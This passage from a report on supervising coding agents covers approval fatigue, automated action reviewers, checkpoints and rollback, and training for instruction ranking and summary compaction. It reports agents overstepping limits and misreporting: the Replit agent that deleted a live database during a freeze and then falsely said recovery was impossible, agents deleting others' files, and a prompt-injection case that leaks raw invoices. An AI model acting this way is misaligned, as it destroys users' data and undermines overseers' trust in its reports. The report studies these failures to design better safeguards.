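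A controlled test gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

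The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to automate approval. The stakes were the same throughout a session, so they don't explain why testers caught fewer commands later on. Habit is the most likely cause, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

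Developers report similar habits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used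 agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Warning developers about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

Too many requests can also lead people to turn approval off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

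Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't by itself make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

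The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the other group. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the requests they saw to go beyond the task.

Some of those approvals were reasonable. Everyone in that group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and the call was harmless, though outside the task. But 17 of 29 also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

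### Requests that leave out the relevant fact

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt omits what makes it harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer sees no reason to refuse.

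They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
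| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last version added a sentence connecting those facts, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. That version did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse).

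These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the shortest prompt, probably because reviewing was their whole job and half the requests were harmful. Reviewers who see one harmful request in hundreds would probably catch a smaller share of them. Still, the study supports a point in Jarmak (2026), *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface has hidden the evidence.

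### Interruptions, and agents that don't ask

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%.

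This could mean that experienced users watch the whole run instead of checking each step. But users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a request. The Decoder also played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

People interrupt agents mainly to correct the work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they interrupt because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command. A destructive command may also finish before anyone can react.

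On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments, and an agent that misunderstands a request without noticing has no reason to ask.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and deliberately left some limits unstated. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, and the agent guessed and tried to delete another person's.

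Claude Code changed something outside the intended scope in 13 tasks, Qwen Code in 24 and Codex in 54. The agents almost never attempted this when the request named its target, and never did when the researchers added the missing limits. An agent could have prevented the mistake by asking whose files they were, but it had to realise that the answer mattered.

A written rule telling an agent to consult a person may not work, since no agent followed the handover rules unaided in the tests of contribution rules. For an action that always needs a person's consent, an "ask" rule in the harness is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent recognizing that it is unsure.

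### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing finished work doesn't interrupt anyone, but agents can produce code faster than people can read it. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post about Meta's automated review system, reports that code changes per developer rose 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

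People may also review agents' code less closely. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests co-written with AI were merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. This could reflect weaker scrutiny or simpler changes.

Companies are therefore automating this kind of review too. OpenAI's reviewer checks over 100,000 outside pull requests a day, according to ZenML, and OpenAI's own developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate shows that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses.

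Meta's system reviewed over 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of human-reviewed code. The system sorts changes by risk, so the ones it accepts should be safer to begin with, and the lower incident rate doesn't show that it reviews the same code better than a person.

Review afterwards works best for reversible changes. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because the user can review the edits later through version control. Later review cannot undo a password leak or recall a sent email. The verdict also has to be binding, since Jarmak notes that a purely advisory review can record a rejection while the change goes ahead anyway.

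### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day for 20 working days, or 4,000 in all, and 0.5% of them are harmful. The number of harmful actions that get through is:

harmful actions that pass = requests × share harmful × (1 − share caught)

If 0.5% of 4,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 5% of those, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, 19 of the 20 harmful actions get through review.

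Suppose that only 10 of each day's 200 requests are irreversible, but that these include half of the harmful ones. The harness sends those 10 to the reviewer and lets the other 190 run. With so few prompts, the reviewer might catch 17% of the harmful requests among the 10, the rate early in the testers' sessions. If the prompts also show the history and combined effect, the reviewer might catch 76%, as in Hossain and colleagues' study.

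| What the person reviews | Share caught | Irreversible harm that passes | Reversible harm that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 requests a day | 5% | 9.5 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| The 10 irreversible ones, with ordinary prompts | 17% | 8.3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The 10 irreversible ones, with fuller prompts | 76% | 2.4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On these assumptions, reducing the number of requests achieves little unless the reviewer also gets better information. Having fewer requests does give the reviewer time to read fuller prompts. At 33 seconds each, 10 requests a day would take under 6 minutes, but 200 would take 110 minutes.

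The 76% is optimistic because harmful requests are much rarer here than in the study. The arrangement also needs a reliable way to identify irreversible actions, and someone has to notice reversible damage in time to undo it.

### The case for automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or rejects the agent's requests in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

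In Claude Code, read-only tools and edits inside the project don't go through this model. It reviews other actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A quick first pass checks each action and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it flags something, a slower second pass reasons about the action and decides. The agent receives the reason for any refusal and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

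*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex and illustrates it with 10,000 actions at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewing model considered the other 720. It refused 7, and the agent found another way to continue in 4 of those cases, so the user had 3 decisions to make instead of 720.

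Both companies argue that constant prompts push people into approving without thinking or switching the checks off. On that view, an automated reviewer should be compared with how people actually review, and by that standard it does well. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The testers approved 800 commands that the reviewer blocked, while it allowed only 6 that they had caught.

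Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### The case against automated reviewers

Automated reviewers miss some harmful actions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The first pass alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so the second pass removed most false alarms but increased the misses. At the rates for both passes together, the reviewer in the worked example would let through an average of 3.4 of the 20 harmful actions and wrongly block about 16 legitimate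 ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

Yang and colleagues found far higher error rates in their deliberately ambiguous tasks. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex, while blocking 10% to 37% of legitimate ones. Stronger models didn't reliably do better. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule the action broke.

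The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rules | Legitimate actions blocked, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the added rules were complete, while users' own rules are often incomplete. But the improvement is large in all three products. An automated reviewer, like the agent it checks, has to be given a rule before it can apply it.

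Even with the rules, reviewers made mistakes. The Claude Code and Qwen Code reviewers couldn't see tool results, so when an agent cancelled a job by its number, they couldn't check whose job it was. Codex's reviewer sometimes recognised that the user hadn't authorised an action but approved it because the likely damage was small. It did this for 16 of 30 such actions that it rated as medium risk.

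Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security. A model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Passing difficult cases to a person only helps if the person makes a good decision. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model decided which actions needed the user's approval, and it correctly referred all 7 that went beyond the task to the users. The users approved 46% of them. They saw the same plain descriptions as everyone else, so telling them why the model had flagged an action might help, though Yan didn't test this.

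## Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state of an agent and its environment, and rollback returns them to that state. Checkpoints and rollback can limit the damage after an agent breaks a rule, provided that someone notices in time and the damage is reversible, but they don't make the agent more likely to follow the rule.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the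 agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

Lemkin learned of the deletion on the ninth day of the project. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent first told him that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since his last login. When he asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it said it had.

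The agent then said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", he wrote in a post that appears in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A model has information about what its harness has saved only if its context describes it, so users should check the recovery options themselves instead of asking the agent.

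Some of the story is still unclear. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. But Lemkin later told Nolan that if he had challenged the agent's claim to have deleted the database, he would have found out "it was wrong". He may have meant only that the data wasn't permanently lost. Much of the public account rests on the agent's own explanations, such as that it had "panicked", and these are as weak as evidence as the confession of Yue's agent.

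Masad announced three changes: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. He presented the planning mode as a response to complaints about the code freeze. This suggests that the freeze had only been an instruction to the model and that the harness did not enforce it.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

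An agent's next action depends on its context and on the state of its environment, meaning the files, databases and other things its tools can read or change. A checkpoint therefore needs to save both. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, for example, lists the agent's memory and the contents of the database among the things a checkpoint saves.

If the harness restores only the files or only the conversation, the two no longer match. Suppose the online shop's agent has changed the limit on discount codes from 10 characters to 20 in the forbidden billing script, and the developer wants to undo this. If the harness restores only the files, the conversation still contains the edit and the passing tests, so the agent may report that long codes now work. If it restores only the conversation, the agent has no record of the edit but finds a limit of 20 in the script. It will probably assume the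 limit was always 20, and the forbidden edit will stay in place.

### How AgentRewind works

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves and restores the two parts together. Let c_t be the agent's context just before the model is called at step t, and let s_t be the state of its working folder at that moment. The checkpoint is the pair:

d_t = (c_t, s_t)

The system then works as follows:

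1. **Save.** The harness records every model call and tool call in a log. It also saves a version of the working folder at each step, in a separate store that the agent doesn't work in.
2. **Ask for options.** When the agent thinks it can't make further progress, it calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints. Each comes with a summary of what the agent did next and which files changed.
3. **Choose.** The agent picks a checkpoint d_k and writes a note, m, about what the failed attempt has taught it. The harness adds m to M, the collection of notes from all earlier rewinds.
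4. **Restore.** The harness returns the folder to s_k by reversing later edits, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones. It returns the context to c_k and inserts the notes in M.
5. **Continue.** The agent carries on from step k with the old files, the old conversation and the new notes.

The harness reads the results of the steps before k from the log instead of repeating them, so a message the agent sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out again.

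In one test task, the agent had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. In one run without rollback, it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. It later made new malformed files, but these didn't match the originals, so the run failed that requirement.

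With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake. It returned to the checkpoint just before it had run the program, which restored the six files and kept the finished repairs to the library. With a note about the destructive setting, it used the right setting on the second attempt and completed the task. An agent that restarted from the beginning after each failure also got the original files back, but it lost its repairs every time and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts.

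To find out how much each part contributed, Zhuang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using GPT-5.4 as the agent.

| What happens after a failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent continues, with no rollback | 62.2% |
| Harness restores files and context, and adds the notes | 87.8% |
| Harness restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Harness restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
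| Harness restores both but adds no notes | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files was clearly worse than having no rollback. It leaves the agent with no record of changes that are still in the files. Rollback without notes also did worse than continuing, probably because the agent had forgotten what went wrong and was liable to repeat it.

### AgentRewind on long engineering tasks

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind mainly on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent can't see the list. When it submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it hasn't met and can then try again. The run ends when the agent has met every requirement or has failed the same one on five submissions in a row.

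In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover work that teammates lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work survives only as data that no branch points to. Removing the passwords properly involves deleting such data, so an agent that does this first destroys the teammates' work.

The researchers compared four ways of responding to a failed submission or preventing one:

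- **Continue:** the agent keeps working from where it is.
- **Restart:** the harness resets the files and the conversation to the beginning and gives the agent a record of its earlier failures.
- **Safety review:** the agent continues, but a small second model examines each action first and blocks those it judges unsafe.
- **AgentRewind:** the agent can continue or return to any earlier checkpoint.

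The table gives the final results, averaged over three runs. Progress is the share of requirements the agent met before its first failure.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4: solved | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: solved | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
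| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

AgentRewind did best on every measure, and its advantage was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, GPT-5.4 mini solved a larger share of tasks with AgentRewind than with restarting, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.102). AgentRewind's advantage was modest on short tasks and much larger on longer ones.

Safety review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. The reviewing model was small, and the harness also blocked an action whenever the reviewer crashed or gave an unreadable answer, so the review probably stopped a lot of legitimate work. But in one run it also stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file that the task instructions prohibited changing, a benefit that the success rate doesn't measure. The results don't include a separate measure of broken rules, so they don't show which strategy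 led to the fewest.

MettleBench is also a favourable test for rollback, because many of its tasks involve operations that the tools can't reverse, such as rewriting a project's history, and agents had no limit on steps or cost. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not design, AgentRewind solved 83.1% of 89 tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing (four fewer tasks) and 70.8% for restarting.

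In another experiment, Zhuang and colleagues copied the states of 50 failed runs and had two agents try to recover from each one. The agent that could only continue from the failed state recovered in 8% of cases, while the agent that could also rewind recovered in 30%.

### When to go back, and what to remember

In AgentRewind, the agent decides whether to go back and how far, so it won't ask for a rollback if it doesn't realise it has gone wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called rollback-induced reflection (RIR), which moves these decisions to separate model calls.

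In RIR, the agent can request a rollback, but this only triggers a review. The system also reviews the run on a schedule, whether or not the agent has asked. After each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewing model gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which determines the number of steps, L, until the next scheduled review:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

By default, L_min is 4 and L_max is 8. If the reviewer sets ρ to 0.75, indicating fairly high concern, the next review comes after 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 steps.

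If the reviewer decides to roll back, a selector looks for the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure. It then chooses the latest checkpoint within that stretch where the cause is absent. An earlier checkpoint would throw away good work, and a later one would leave the agent with the same problem.

RIR is also more selective than AgentRewind about what the agent remembers. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a mug in a cupboard, picks it up and then gets stuck. After a rollback to the point before it opened the cupboard, it is still useful for the agent to know where the mug is, but the agent is no longer holding it. RIR remembers the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reasons for the last failure. It leaves out claims about the agent's current situation, which the restored checkpoint supplies.

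Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web research and other tools. RIR had the highest average success rate across these tasks with each of three models. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, it averaged 69.4%, compared with 62.9% for the next best, an agent with no recovery method.

In the science experiments, rollback and memory of the failure helped much more together than separately. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of the experiments without any recovery method, 69.4% with only rollback, 70.5% with only the memory, and 76.8% with both. The scheduled reviews seem to have helped too, since the success rate dropped to 73.4% when only the agent could trigger a review.

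More rollbacks don't necessarily mean better results. With DeepSeek-V3, an earlier system called GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per science task, while RIR rolled back about once. GA-Rollback's success rate was 53.5%, well below that of the agent that couldn't roll back at all. Yu and colleagues prove that a system free to choose any checkpoint can in principle do at least as well as one that must always restart, because restarting is one of its options. In practice, the system can still choose a bad checkpoint.

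Neither research team tested the other's system, so it isn't clear which works better. Both measured whether agents completed tasks in environments that the harness could almost completely restore.

### Three kinds of reversal

Outside a test environment, an agent can make many changes that its harness can't undo. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, and it skips some of the contents, such as files that hold secrets. It can't undo a network request or a change to an outside service. Yue's mail was presumably on a mail server, so restoring the files on her Mac mini would not have brought her emails back.

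*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, distinguishes three operations that people often call rollback. The examples in the table come from the invented shop.

| What needs reversing | Example | Method | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own state | A false note that the payment tests are broken | Restore an earlier version | Decisions that relied on the note |
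| A half-finished workflow | The agent has reserved the goods and charged the card, but can't book a delivery | Carry out an offsetting action for each finished step | A charge and a refund on the customer's statement |
| An effect on an outside system | A customer has received the wrong person's order details by email | Depends on the outside system, and often there is none | What the customer has read |

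The first kind takes more than restoring the note. If later sessions ignored failing tests because of the note, someone also has to find the code those sessions wrote. Ding and colleagues argue that every action should link to the records that justified it. When one of those records turns out to be wrong, the developer has a limited list of decisions to check.

The second kind needs compensation, which means taking another action to offset the first. Database engineers have long handled lengthy transactions this way, using a design called a saga that pairs each step with an action to offset it, such as a refund for a charge or a release for a reservation. If the shop's agent can't book a delivery, the harness works backwards through the finished steps, refunding the card and then releasing the goods. Ding and colleagues describe a system by Chang and Geng that applies this design to groups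 of planning agents.

Compensation doesn't return the world to its earlier state. The customer may wait days for the refund, and someone else may have missed the chance to buy the reserved goods. Compensation also works only if a developer has written an offsetting action for each step and that action succeeds. A refund, for example, is a new request to the payment company, and that request can fail.

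No compensating action can fully undo a sent message. The agent can apologize or ask the recipient to delete the email, but the recipient may already have read it or passed it on. A leaked password can't be taken back either, although changing the password makes the leaked copy useless. The harness therefore has to control such actions before they happen. It can delay them until the end of the task, for example by queuing outgoing emails and sending them only after the rest of the work has passed its checks. It can also class them as irreversible and require a person's approval.

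Few researchers have studied rollback in agents. Ding and colleagues found some form of it in only 27 of the 435 works they examined. That count includes all three kinds, and the researchers say that reversing outside effects, the most important kind, is rarer still. They also found that none of the works measured how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what resources it required.

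### Payments that go through twice

Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a harness restores an agent to a point before a payment that has already gone through. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again.

Banks and payment companies normally detect repeated requests by a unique reference, like the idempotency key in Dhuri's tasks. This works because an ordinary program resends exactly the same request after a crash, including the reference.

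A restored agent writes its request again and may word it differently or make up a new reference. This can happen even at settings meant to make a model's output repeatable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. If the reference changes, the bank receives two properly formed requests and pays both, and each payment looks legitimate in its records.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The payment went through twice in all 10 trials in which they restored the agent, and in none of the 10 trials without a restoration. The experiment was small and used only one model. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of tools running twice, or of related problems with side effects, for all of them. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

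Restoring an agent's context can also give it back a manager's one-time approval that it has already used. In a small test, a simulated service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

As a solution, Zheng and colleagues propose that the harness keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restoration, a small model compares each new request with the log. If the agent is trying to repeat an action, the harness returns the recorded reply instead of performing the action again. If the request differs in substance, for example by naming another recipient, the harness blocks it until someone confirms that the agent should take a new course. The researchers haven't built or tested this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes.

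For payments, a simpler measure might be enough. The harness could create the reference itself from something fixed, such as the invoice number, so that a second request for the same invoice would carry the same reference. The notes in AgentRewind and RIR could also help, since an agent that has read "the payment to Bob went through" has less reason to pay him again. But the agent may overlook a note, because it is only text in the context.

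### Noticing the violation and not repeating it

Rollback can't begin until a person or program notices a problem. On MettleBench, a program alerted the agent each time its work failed, and Zhuang and colleagues list this reliance on outside checks as a limitation. In the shop, all the tests passed after the agent edited the forbidden billing script, so nothing would have prompted an agent with AgentRewind to roll back. RIR's reviewer might have caught the edit, but only if it had been given the rule. Detecting a broken constraint therefore depends on gates, tests and reviewers that check for it specifically.

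Delay makes recovery harder. Replit's *Data recovery* says that customers on its Core plan can return a live database to any point in the past seven days, so someone who discovers a deletion on the eighth day can no longer recover the data this way. Restoring the database also removes the good changes made since the restore point, so a shop that restores yesterday's database loses today's orders unless it has another record of them.

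The restored agent also has to behave differently the second time, but a checkpoint preserves the conditions that led to the violation. If compaction had removed the rule before the checkpoint was saved, the restored context won't contain it either, and with nothing else changed, the agent would run roughly the same risk again. The harness should go back to a point before the compaction or, more simply, put the rule back word for word.

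A note about the failure may not be enough if the agent broke a rule it could see, as one of Nijkamp and colleagues' helper sessions did. After a serious violation, it is safer to add a gate before letting the agent continue. Replit's separation of the databases is one such control, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, regardless of what it remembers about the earlier failure.

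## Constraints built into the model, and what scaffolding leaves uncovered

A model that retained constraints on its own would need much less scaffolding. A user could state a rule once in an ordinary message, and the agent would still follow it many hours and several compactions later, without an instruction file, pinned text or a gate. Developers could test for this by removing those supports and measuring the violation rate.

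### What training can store

Training can put general norms into the weights, but not a rule like Yue's, which didn't exist until she typed it. It can still teach the agent to notice such rules, copy them into summaries and check them before acting. But the rule itself is text, and the agent loses it if the text disappears.

The formula for the violation rate shows where training could help. Better summaries would raise r, the share of sessions that retain the rule. Training agents to follow instructions more reliably would lower v_kept, the violation rate when the rule is present. Training them to be more cautious in general would lower v_lost, the rate when the rule is missing, because a cautious agent might ask before deleting hundreds of emails even after losing the instruction to wait.

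Developers have made progress on general caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible security task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test.

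### Training models to rank instructions

An agent receives text from several sources, and developers train models to give some of them more authority than others. OpenAI's order is system message, developer message, user message, tool result. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define what following this order means. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions from source i. Starting with the highest authority, the model narrows the set like this:

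Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model ignores the user's request because no reply can satisfy both. If the user instead asks for an answer in French, the model can answer in French and still keep the PIN secret.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. Each task had a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program that checked the reply. A second model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and revised it based on which attempts worked. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini couldn't score well by refusing everything.

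Across 16 tests, the share of replies that respected the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Ordinary conversation got slightly worse, with the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 71% to 66% and a score designed to reflect users' preferences falling from 0.46 to 0.40.

These tests concern conflicts between instructions the model can see, so they don't show whether a rule lasts through a long task. The ranking also wouldn't have settled Yue's case, because her rule and her later messages both came from her and so had the same rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and ranks a user's standing configuration above that user's messages. A standing rule against deleting mail would then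 outrank a later request to delete some. That protects the user from a careless message, but a user who had changed their mind would have to edit the configuration first.

Two other methods involve different compromises. *HIPO* (2026) trains a model to be as useful to the user as possible while keeping its expected compliance with the system prompt above a set threshold. Because the threshold applies to an average, some replies can still break the rules, which may be acceptable for a formatting rule but not for a ban on deleting mail. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to work out which instruction ranks higher before they answer, so each reply requires more reasoning.

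Any ranking also gives authority to wrong instructions. Xu and Wu blamed this kind of training for coding agents following outdated instruction files instead of the code.

### Training on long tasks

Developers also train models on tasks that don't fit in one context window. For *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproducing research papers. They split each record into overlapping pieces and trained an open model on them. The model's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average number of turns per task rose from 115 to 733. Further training with gradually increasing time limits raised the score to 62.6.

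Every piece began with the task description and the paper, so the researchers had in effect built pinning into the training. The model practised working for a long time with its instructions in view, but it did not practise carrying them through a summary.

Other developers include compaction in training. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* introduced the company's first model trained to work this way. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain how Cursor does it for its coding model, Composer. During training, Composer stops at a set context length, summarises its work and continues from the summary. The final result of the task determines the reward for everything Composer wrote, including the summaries, so it becomes less likely to write summaries that leave out something the task needed.

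Composer learned to write summaries of about 1,000 tokens. Cursor compared these with summaries of over 5,000 tokens produced by a carefully written prompt. On Cursor's own tests, Composer's summaries halved the performance lost to compaction.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, used a similar method on two open models. To test how much the summary matters, they first kept the same agent and changed only the model that summarised its work. The agent solved 49.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best. Training the two open models jointly on acting and summarising then raised their success rates by 4.9 to 6.7 percentage points on two sets of coding tasks. The method became part of the training of a much larger model, GLM-5.2.

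Both projects base the reward on whether the task succeeded. But Salle and colleagues found that summaries can lose rules without lowering the score. When that happens, a reward based on the score doesn't train the model to keep those rules.

Li and colleagues chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a measure designed by hand might miss details the agent needs to continue. That makes sense for improving task success, but an agent can often continue without remembering its constraints. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the same Codex line as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, dropped all three rules against cheating in 80% of its summaries. If OpenAI trained both models on compaction in the same way, that training didn't teach GPT-5.3-Codex to keep such rules.

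Developers could address this by putting rules into the training tasks and reducing the reward when an agent breaks one after compaction. Someone would have to write varied rules and reliable checks for them, and a faulty check would teach the model the wrong behaviour.

### Training summaries to preserve behaviour

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) gives a way to reward good summaries without listing what they should contain. Its principle is that an agent should behave after compaction as it would have with the full conversation.

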